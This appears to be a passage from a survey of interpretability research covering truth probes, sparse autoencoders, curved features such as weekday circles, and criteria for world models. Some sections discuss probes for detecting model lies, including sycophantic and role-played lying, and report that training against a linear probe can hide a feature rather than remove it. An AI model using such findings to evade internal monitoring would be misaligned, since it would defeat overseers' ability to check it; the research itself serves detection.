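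Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) objected that these probes fail in basic ways. A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" did not work on statements such as "Paris is not in France". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traced this failure through the layers of a network. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUC near zero in layers 4 to 10, meaning they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

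A consistent reversal is more informative than a chance score. It is what one would expect if the early layers encode whether "Paris" and "France" belong together but have not yet combined that with the "not". Such a match is the XOR of "true" and "negated". On affirmative statements it always agrees with truth, so a probe uses both, as with the accidental XOR features described earlier. What happens on negated statements depends on their strengths. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, so that a match means ts = 1. Suppose the activation is (αt, βts), with truth at strength α and matching at strength β. A difference of means fitted to affirmative statements points along (α, β). Its score for any statement is

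α²t + β²ts = t(α² + β²s).

For a negated statement this is t(α² − β²). The probe is wrong whenever matching is stronger than truth, as it might be in early layers, and right once truth is stronger. According to Ying and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the earlier failures using a two-dimensional truth subspace. Training the probe on both affirmative and negated statements solves this problem, because the matching term then averages out.

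Later work found other limits. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes to predict whether three language models had answered questions correctly. The probes transferred between sets of general factual questions but not to more specialised tasks, and the paper concludes that each type of task has its own truth direction, at right angles to the others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether every model has a truth direction, and finds that simple probes are enough to identify it in models that represent truth distinctly. Results from Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest a practical remedy, which is to train probes on more varied data. Their probes lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data when trained on a single data set, but were reliable across tasks when trained on more than 40 varied data sets.

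Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile these results, working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55 on both. In the first, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the second, the model is told to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this second kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary truths. However, a single probe trained on all the data sets did well on each of them.

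They explain this by proposing that a network has many directions related to truth, some general and some specific to one kind of statement, and that a probe trained on narrow data picks up a mixture of them. To separate the general directions from the specific ones, they first fitted probes to all the data and projected out the directions found, as in iterative nullspace projection. They then fitted new probes to each kind of statement alone. These still did well on their own kind of statement but close to chance on the rest.

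They also showed that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether two probes agree. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, which suggests opposite meanings. But activations vary much less along the second axis, so the two probes rank most inputs in the same order. Weighting each axis by its variance gives a similarity of (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83. Across pairs of data sets, this weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Some reports that truth directions are unrelated may therefore result from the choice of similarity measure.

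The general direction does not seem to control a model's output. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along both kinds of direction while it evaluated correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05, multiplying the odds by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from factual statements. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may build the general direction out of several specific ones, in which case the network itself would not use it as a variable.

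Training a model to be a helpful assistant also seems to change these directions. Probes for ordinary truths detected flattering lies with an AUC of 0.74 in Llama-70B before that training, but only 0.62 in the assistant version.

### Likely, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events

Averaging word vectors gives the same result for "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", because both sentences contain the same words. Sentences like these therefore test for information that this static baseline lacks. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used them to study how language models represent what could happen. It distinguished four categories: probable events, such as chilling a drink with ice; improbable ones, such as using snow; impossible ones, such as using fire; and inconceivable ones, such as using yesterday.

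For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took matched sentences and calculated the difference between the two categories' mean activations at the final full stop. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one lay farther along this "modal difference vector". They computed the vectors from one data set, in which the impossible events break laws of physics and the descriptions of inconceivable events use an abstract noun where an object should be, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. They then tested the vectors on three other data sets with different violations, including laptops that buy things and people born with wings.

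They compared the vectors with the probability that the model assigns to each sentence. Sentence probability is a strong baseline, because *Shades of Zero* (2025), the source of the first data set, had found that it separates the four categories on average. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories, and also beat principal components and random directions. The same was true on the sentences designed to be misleading, including those that differ only in word order. In smaller models the results were mixed, and sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

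The vectors also predicted how people classify events. Lepori and colleagues used each sentence's position along three of the vectors to fit a logistic regression to the share of people who chose each category. The examples below use Gemma-2-9B and show the share of people who called an event possible, followed by two predictions of that share.

| Someone is about to … | People | From the vectors | From sentence probability |
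|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability gave the regression only one number, but principal components and random directions gave it three and also did worse than the vectors. The prediction for staying awake falls as the period gets longer, although the sentences differ by only one word. Making that distinction requires some knowledge of human limits, whether or not that knowledge amounts to a theory of how bodies work.

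The distinctions appear in a regular order during training. The model first separates inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and last improbable from impossible, a distinction young children also find hard. The same order holds from early layers to late ones and from small models to large ones.

Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that steering along the vectors changes what a model writes. They are more tentative about what each vector means. A sentence's position along the vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events correlates with people's ratings of how easy the sentence is to imagine, and they propose that people may use imagination to make the same distinction. But the sentences used to produce this vector contrast concrete nouns with abstract ones, and the vector also correlates with whether a sentence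 mentions physical objects, so it may partly measure concreteness.

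## Finding structure in activations without labels

Modal difference vectors, like the other probes and directions described so far, start from properties that researchers have already named. A network may also represent properties that nobody has thought to look for, so several methods search for patterns in the activations first and interpret them afterwards.

### Top-activating examples and principal components

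The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs and list those that activate a given unit or direction most strongly. A person, or now often another language model, then looks for what these inputs have in common and writes a label.

Such a list shows only one end of the scale. If the toy network from the opening section received thousands of European cities, the top twenty along its direction (1, 2) might all be in Russia. A reader would label the direction "Russian cities", although it encodes the longitude of every city. The list also depends on which inputs are used. In some small language models, certain directions encoded whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but their top examples from general text suggested narrower meanings.

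Principal components are computed from all the activations. The first is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to those before it. For the toy network's four cities, the first component points along roughly (1, −0.42) and accounts for 93% of the variance. The only direction that affects the output, (1, 2), is almost at right angles to it and accounts for about 8%. A direction that accounts for much of the variance therefore isn't necessarily one the network uses.

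A layer has no more principal components than dimensions, so the components cannot separate features stored in superposition. Plotting the first two or three is still useful because it can reveal a shape that nobody was looking for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions that can outnumber the dimensions and need not be at right angles. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, one per dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

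z = ReLU(Wx + b),

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c.

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation x̂. The second penalizes using many entries or large strengths, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each direction must have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many entries may be active at once.

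Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional layer has the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the activation is (2.2, 1.6). An encoder whose three rows of weights are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1.33, 1), with no bias, gives scores of 1, 2 and −1.33. The ReLU sets the last to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly from two directions:

1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

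The strengths add up to 3. The first and third directions could also rebuild the activation, but with strengths of 2.2 and 1.6, which add up to 3.8. The penalty therefore favours the first solution.

The penalty also favors strengths that are too small. With λ = 1, lowering them from 1 and 2 to about 0.69 and 1.69 adds a squared error of 0.31 but reduces the penalty by 0.62. If the dictionary gained a fourth direction pointing at (2.2, 1.6), that entry alone could rebuild the activation with a strength of 2.72, which is penalized less than the original total of 3. A large dictionary may therefore acquire an entry for a common combination of features even if the network stores the features separately.

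Each entry of the encoder's output is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, passed through a ReLU, so a hyperplane separates the activations that make it positive from those that don't. Training the autoencoder in effect fits many linear probes at once, using reconstruction and sparsity instead of labels.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that autoencoders trained on language model activations learned dictionaries in which many entries were activated most strongly by examples with an obvious theme. Larger dictionaries followed in 2024. Anthropic trained one with 34 million entries and suggested there might be orders of magnitude more features to find. Researchers mostly judged dictionaries by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how easily people could label the entries, but neither measure tests whether the network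 uses those entries.

### Comparisons with plain linear probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a harder test. They reasoned that if a dictionary's entries correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few entries should need less data and be less easily misled than one built on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page, and ran the examples through Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average strengths differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

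The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured it on separate test data, both with and without the autoencoder among the options.

With plentiful data, the autoencoder was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average test score. It did not improve the average score when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. Compared directly with ordinary logistic regression, it also did not help when some training labels were wrong. Logistic regression did better overall across eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

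Labels for the entries explained part of this last failure. In a task of detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, the eight selected entries included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the entry that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC by 0.024 in the new conditions. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a task about whether a passage answers a question.

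An encoder computes the strengths of dictionary entries from the activation, so the strengths cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They could have helped only by presenting the activation's information in a better form, and on these tasks they did not. Every task came with labels, so the comparison is weaker evidence about searching for unknown properties. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried some exploratory uses that others had recommended, such as detecting misleading patterns and poor-quality data. The dictionaries looked promising, but simple baselines achieved similar results. The researchers do not rule out benefits elsewhere, and they cite earlier work in which dictionary entries helped to find and remove bias in classifiers.

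### Whether a catalogue of directions can describe a network

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would fully describe a network, which would let them check every feature for signs of danger. There is good evidence that some meaningful directions exist, but critics argued in 2024 that fulfilling this hope requires much more. The whole computation would have to consist of operations on such directions, and each direction would need to have one meaning that people can understand without studying the rest of the network.

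The second requirement assumes that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of hundreds of breeds, and the autoencoder's loss doesn't determine which description is right. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six dictionary entries would describe them, but a larger dictionary could instead learn nine, one for each combination. At the extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every training example would rebuild the activations perfectly without explaining them.

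Some internal variables may have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a network could count how many times it has repeated a step, as ordinary computer programs often do. Nobody would recognise such a counter from a list of texts that activate it. Its meaning comes from its role in the computation, so researchers would have to understand that role before they could interpret the counter.

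The objection to the first requirement comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program may always move knights correctly because of how its parts work together, without containing a statement that knights move in an L shape. If applying a rule always required looking up a stored version of it, the program would need another rule for applying the stored one, and so on without end. AlphaZero may prefer a move because of the outcome of its whole search through many possible continuations, without storing its reasons anywhere. By the same argument, a system could pursue a goal without having a direction that represents it, and a search through the system's features would not find the goal.

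Defenders of dictionaries can accept much of this. A direction that exposes one dangerous behaviour is useful even if the dictionary is incomplete, although an incomplete dictionary cannot establish that a network is safe. Defenders can also argue that the linear representation hypothesis concerns how a network stores its variables, so non-linear operations on those variables do not contradict it. This reply is weaker if those operations account for most of what the network computes, because a list of stored variables then explains little. A failure to find understandable directions does not refute the hypothesis either, since the network might use directions that mean nothing to people. Nobody has yet devised an experiment that clearly distinguishes this possibility from the hypothesis being false.

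Researchers also dispute whether features are the variables of the network's own algorithm. Suppose a network sorts images of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes by computing colour and shape separately. A dictionary might instead contain one entry for each of the four kinds of object, since one active entry is sparser than two. This dictionary would misrepresent the algorithm, and it might mislead someone predicting the network's response to a green cube. It would still be useful for testing, because if the network behaves the same way within each group, a tester can check four cases instead of every image.

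Identifying the variables a network actually uses is hard even when the network is very small. Researchers first explained one network, which added numbers on a clock-like cycle, as having a layer that multiplied sines and cosines. This described the layer's results well but didn't explain how the layer produced them. A later hypothesis was that the layer approximated squares and subtracted them, and then another analysis found that it approximated an integral. "Feature" can therefore mean a memorised case, a useful grouping of cases or an actual step in the computation, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

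### Circles for days and months

Some features have a shape that no single direction can describe. In 2024 Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They replaced the model's representation with points on this circle to test its effect on the output. Months form a circle too. A simple version of the weekday circle gives day number k the activation

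(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

with Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6. Sunday and Monday are then neighbours, as they are in time, which would be impossible if the days lay in order along a line.

Moving an activation in a straight line from one day to another takes it off the circle on which the days lie. That circle has radius 1, but halfway from Monday to Thursday the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, at a point that no ordinary sentence about a day would produce. This point is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday, the days it should lie between.

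In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for a model's output. The paper is part of a 2026 series on curved features from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities, which form a circle too, because a model that answers "Friday" gives most of its remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

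The researchers then replaced the activation with 50 successive points on a path from one day to another. When the path followed the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. When the path was a straight line, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle other words sometimes became more probable than any day. The researchers call moving along the curve manifold steering, after the mathematical term for a smooth curve or surface.

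Each cell in the table gives the number for the curve, then the number for a straight path. The first results column gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of outputs. The next column measures how far the steered outputs strayed from the model's normal ones, so lower is better. For the last column, the researchers searched for activations that would move the output smoothly along its own curve. The first R² measures how closely the path they found matched the activation curve, and the second measures how closely a straight line matched it.

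| Task | Correlation of distances | Departure from normal outputs | R² with the activation curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The last column gives the strongest evidence that the curve matters, because the search started from the outputs and still led back towards the curve in the activations. The match is far from perfect, especially for ages. The activations also came from layer 28 of 32, where the model has little left to compute before it answers, so some agreement between activations and outputs is expected. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the answer itself, and they leave the intermediate steps of a calculation to later work.

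The two methods differ only between the endpoints. Both paths end at the average activation for the target day, so someone who only wanted to change "Monday" to "Thursday" could use either. The curve is better for small or gradual changes.

Another experiment used structure that the model could not have learned in training. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over it, written as a list of words. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet. Distances along this sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances between the outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering along one dimension of the sheet moved the predicted position mostly vertically, and steering along the other moved it mostly horizontally.

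The researchers fitted these curves and sheets using labels they already had, namely the order of the days and the layout of the grid. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the manifold from the activations instead.

### Features that are functions

*Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "feature field" for a feature whose value is a function. A single number can describe a car's position, but describing how much confidence a network assigns to each possible position takes a function. Another example is a function that gives the value of every square to a player.

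A linear field probe extends the linear probe to read a function over an underlying space from a network's activations. It has a list of weights for every point of the space, where an ordinary probe has only one list. The dot product of the activation with the weights for a point gives the function's value there. Together, these lists trace out a curve or surface in activation space, whose geometry provably determines exactly which functions the network can represent in a linearly readable way. There is evidence that such fields emerge in transformers.

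The weekday circle gives a simple case. If the weights for a point at angle t are (cos t, sin t), an activation (a, b) represents the function

f(t) = a cos t + b sin t.

This always has a single peak, whatever a and b are. It could represent "probably Wednesday", with neighbouring days somewhat less likely, but not "either Monday or Thursday", with a dip between them. Adding cos 2t and sin 2t to the weights would allow functions with two peaks, but would require two more dimensions.

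Curves may also represent uncertainty about numbers. In *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a model a series of integers and found curved structures representing its estimates of the integers' mean and variance. Steering along the curve could change the estimated mean.

### The mountain-car experiment

Goodfire's clearest demonstration of curved features involves a small network and a simulated car. Goodfire uses it in *The World Inside Neural Networks* to introduce these features to a wider audience. In mountain car, a standard exercise for learning programs, a car sits in a valley and has to build up speed to climb out. Its position ranges from −1.2, at a wall on the left, to 0.6 on the right. At each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither.

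Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next image of this scene from the current image and the chosen action. An encoder compresses the image to 64 numbers. A recurrent part combines these with the action and its memory of earlier steps, and a decoder uses the result to predict the change from the current image to the next. The input does not include the car's position as a number.

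The researchers ran 100 simulations and collected the encoder's activations. When they plotted the first three principal components, the activations lay roughly along a curve, with those for neighbouring car positions next to each other. They divided the car's positions into small intervals, averaged the activations in each and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

They then steered the activation from position −0.4 to position 0.4, decoding an image at each of 20 points along the way. When the points lay on the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they lay on a straight line between the same two endpoints, the car blurred or appeared in several places at once, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire describes large regions of activation space in which the decoder produces garbled images. Some straight paths also cross the curve at an unrelated position, and the car suddenly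 appears there.

The curve bends back on itself, bringing activations for the wall and the goal close together although they represent opposite ends of the scene. Straight-line distances between activations are therefore almost useless for estimating distances between positions. Their correlation with distances in "behaviour space" is 0.06, compared with 0.99 for distances measured along the curve.

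The figure of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems. For the language models, behaviour meant the probabilities of the next word. Here, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the probability of each position from how close the encoder's activation was to the average activation for that position. Both distances come from the same activations, so their agreement is unsurprising. The decoded images are better evidence because they come from the rest of the network, though the comparison is by eye.

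The experiment shows that a network can represent a single number along a curve and use it in that form. It doesn't establish how well a linear probe could read the position. A linear probe can read position from a curve, as in the earlier example with activation (z, z²), but a probe with moderate weights gives similar readings for neighbouring activations, so it would not easily distinguish the wall from the goal.

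### How a dictionary splits a curve

Sparse autoencoders can rebuild curved features, but their entries may give little indication that a curve exists. For example, a dictionary with the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) rebuilds each of the seven days on their circle exactly. The strengths of its entries act as coordinates on the circle's plane, and their sum averages 1.27 over the seven days. A dictionary with one direction pointing at each day also rebuilds every day exactly, but with a single active entry of strength 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, whose separate entries for "Monday" and "Tuesday" do not show that the days are neighbours.

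Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the first solution capture and the second shattering. Dilution lies between them, with many partly redundant entries covering overlapping stretches of the curve. In artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes, the shapes shattered when very few entries could be active at once. Capture was best when about four could be active, and larger numbers led to dilution.

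They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many dictionary entries were needed to reconstruct a known curve. Accuracy kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied, so the dictionaries had diluted the curve across too many entries. On the curve for calendar years, some entries were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in a particular decade. On the temperature curve, an entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covered one end and an entry for extreme heat covered the other.

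Those two labels at least suggest a common subject. Goodfire gives a harder example, a structure in Llama's activations that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. The dictionary rebuilt it with 23 entries, whose automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, parties in legal cases and the boundaries between XML tags. Someone reading these labels one at a time probably wouldn't guess that the entries had anything to do with rhyme.

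Bhalla and colleagues tried to group the entries that cover the same curve without using labels. Comparing directions worked poorly, because entries that cover neighbouring parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Instead, they recorded which entries were active together and fitted an Ising model, a model from physics that gives each pair of entries a coupling. A positive coupling means that two entries are active together more than their individual frequencies and their links with other entries would explain, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. Either can be a sign that the entries belong to the same curve.

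Grouping entries by these couplings recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had specified, which orders scientific passages by how much measurement error or imprecision they describe. However, the comparison of grouping methods used only three known structures with three entries each, and a simpler measure, how often entries are active together, did about as well as the couplings. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround until better methods exist. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes such a method for vision networks, which arranges dictionary entries in blocks so that a block can represent a curved feature.

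Bhalla and colleagues' account could also explain two known problems with dictionaries. Training an autoencoder twice often gives different entries, which would happen if many sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well. Steering along one entry often works badly, perhaps because it pushes the activation off the curve. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not show how much of either problem comes from curvature. Bhalla and colleagues also call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations satisfy its strict mathematical definition.

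### Features encoded by distance

A feature can be present in the activations even when no hyperplane separates the examples well. Suppose one class of activations is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and another around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. Both classes have the same mean, so by the result behind LEACE a logistic regression can do no better than give every point the same probability. If the classes are equally common, a straight line can still classify the points better than guessing. The best line touches the inner circle, cuts off a third of the outer one and classifies about 67% of the points correctly. The sum x₁² + x₂² is 1 for every point in the first class and 4 for every point in the second, so a single threshold on that sum separates them perfectly.

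A small text classifier built as a teaching puzzle has a feature that linear probes miss. The classifier detects eight properties of short texts, such as whether they mention food or a country. In one hidden layer of 64 units, linear probes found seven of these properties with an AUC of at least 0.995. For country, the linear probe's AUC was 0.487, about the same as guessing, but a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.987.

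The classifier stored country mostly along the direction it used for food. The sign of an activation's position along this direction indicated whether the text mentioned food, and its distance from zero indicated whether the text mentioned a country. In a simplified example, texts that mention only food lie at 3, those that mention neither at −3, those that mention both at 0.5, and those that mention only a country at −0.5. A boundary at zero identifies food correctly, but no single boundary separates the texts that mention a country from those that don't. In the real classifier, the squared position along the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. Food and country occurred independently in the data, so a correlation between them can't explain this result.

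A standard autoencoder entry has the same limitation as a probe. It is active on only one side of a hyperplane, so no single entry along the food direction could be active only for the texts near zero.

The classifier is a puzzle, so it shows that this kind of encoding is possible, but not that it is common. Another small classifier acquired a similar encoding when training rewarded it for preventing a linear probe from detecting country. By the end, the AUC for detecting country was 0.52 with a linear probe and 0.97 with a non-linear one, and the network still identified countries with about 95% accuracy. Training that penalises whatever a linear probe detects may therefore hide a feature without removing it.

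### Where straight directions still work

Many properties seem to lie along straight directions, or close enough for most purposes. In the Othello network, adding a direction for "mine" changed the predicted moves correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark's non-linear probes predicted places and dates only slightly better than their linear ones. Goodfire itself calls linear models "surprisingly powerful" and accepts that steering along a straight line works when the feature is linear.

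Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested whether directions in a language model's activations match how people rate words. They took 32 scales, such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly, from a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated words. For each scale, they averaged the differences between the model's activations for ten pairs of opposites to get a direction, then measured where 360 other words lay along it. These positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8.

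When words that people rated high on one scale also tended to be rated high on another, the directions for the two scales had high cosine similarity. The first three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance of the 32 directions in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 9% if the directions had been at right angles to each other.

Steering confirmed that the overlap between directions affects the model's output. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed the activation for a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of scales, the size of these side effects followed the cosine similarity between the directions. They changed only the activations at the word being rated, so the effect could not come from directly forcing the model's next word. The side effects were much smaller in the larger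 model, but so were the intended effects.

These scales run between opposites, whereas days repeat in a cycle and the car's positions are ordered along a track, so the two sets of evidence concern different kinds of property. Wurgaft and colleagues say their approach is still untested on abstract tendencies such as refusing requests or flattering the user, which are common targets for steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline fitted only straight directions and did not compare them with curves, so they would have missed a slight bend in any of their 32 scales.

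## Internal criteria and behavioural tests for a world model

Each of the scales, circles and curves described so far represents one property. The claim that a network has a world model is broader, and people who make it often mean different things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that the term's many uses obscure as much as they clarify, and proposes a definition that covers an agent's actions as well as its observations. In 2025, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had proposed a more modest definition, which leaves out actions and requires only that a network's activations represent the current state of the world. A group led by Keyon Vafa mostly tests networks' behaviour without examining their internals. Examining activations and testing behaviour can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

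### Two routes from the world to its model

The definition involves the world W, the data X that the network receives about it, the activation Z at some layer, the output Y, and the proposed model M. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network controls a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the living room, X is the image from the robot's camera, Y is the signal to its motors, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan.

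The layer contains the model if two routes from the world to M give the same result. One route goes through the network. The camera photographs the room, the network turns the photograph into an activation, and a map g turns the activation into a position. The other route, φ, goes straight from the room to the floor plan, as when a person measures where the robot is. The condition is

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

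for every state w of the world, where α is the process that produces the data and f₁ is the part of the network up to Z. Real networks satisfy it only approximately.

Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise every layer would contain a world model, because anyone could pick an arbitrary g and define M as its output. In practice g is usually a linear probe. Restricting φ is harder, since nobody can describe something like a living room mathematically. Li and colleagues allow any φ that a person can readily understand, such as a human labeller's judgment, and admit that this criterion is vague.

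The toy network from the opening section satisfies the condition. If M is longitude and g is 6 + 15 × score, the two routes agree to within 0.15 degrees for all four cities. The routes could agree for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

A world model is "learned" if no equally simple map can read M directly from the data. The toy network fails this test if its input has a separate unit for each city, because a weighted sum of the inputs can then give the longitude by using each city's longitude as the weight on its unit. Other failures are harder to spot, as with a pendulum, whose state consists of its angle and speed. By Floris Takens's theorem, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of a system with n variables, so five readings of the angle are generally enough for the pendulum. A network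 that receives these readings and represents the pendulum's full state may only be passing on information already in its input.

A world model is "emergent" if no simple map can recover M from the network's output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment in its last layers, so finding sentiment there does not show an emergent world model. The toy network's world model is emergent because the outputs "west" and "east" do not determine a longitude. Researchers also use "emergent" in an unrelated sense, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

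A world model M is causal if the rest of the network depends on it. Formally, some map from M must predict at least one aspect of the output that varies. If M predicts the whole output, it is causally complete. Longitude is causally complete in the toy network, which outputs "west" whenever the decoded longitude is below 6 degrees. The sentiment neuron is only partly causal, since it influences the tone of a review without determining the next character. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT.

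Finally, a world model may be "local", meaning that it works for only some inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a language model tuned on English descriptions of actions in a narrow setting. Its activations represented the state of that setting, but nobody showed that this representation mattered when the model processed text about anything else. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most that researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

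### The Othello board and the map of places

The table applies these conditions to the Othello network trained on random games and the coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2, both discussed in earlier sections.

| Condition | Othello board | Coordinates of places |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes agree | Yes, for over 99% of squares | Roughly, with an R² of about 0.9 |
| Learned | No for empty squares, probably yes for colours | Partly |
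| Emergent | Yes, if the output shows only which moves are legal | Untested |
| Causal | Yes in the middle layers, no in the last two | Untested, apart from a small test on dates |
| Valid beyond a local region | Yes, even for impossible positions | No, probes fail on a new continent |

Whether a square is empty fails the "learned" condition, because a weighted sum over the list of moves can determine it. Discs never leave the board, so a square outside the centre is occupied if it appears anywhere in the list. A disc's colour, which later moves can flip, is more likely to be learned, because even non-linear probes failed to recover it from an untrained network.

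The board meets the "emergent" condition because different positions can have the same legal moves, so no function could recover the board from the list of legal moves alone. A real network also gives each move a probability, and small differences between those probabilities might reveal more about the position.

Li and colleagues say that more work would be needed to show that the coordinates of places are learned, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Barenholtz's later comparison with static word vectors supports this caution. The condition is also hard to apply here, because if the input has a separate unit for each word, a weighted sum can store a longitude for every word, just as it can for the toy network's four cities. A fairer version would require a weighted sum fitted on some names to work on others. By that standard, Llama-2's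 coordinates are learned only to the extent that they improve on those from static vectors.

### Two histories that lead to the same place

Behavioural tests start from the idea that a system with a good model of the world should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, made this precise for worlds that are deterministic finite automata. Such a world has a finite set of states and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or marks the token as invalid. In a street map, for example, the state is the driver's current intersection and destination, the tokens are compass directions, and a direction is invalid if no street leads that way.

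The usual behavioural test is whether a network's most probable next token is valid. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which always gives probability to exactly the valid tokens has recovered the automaton, but a nearly perfect score is only weak evidence that it has. Their example is a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the game so far, predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

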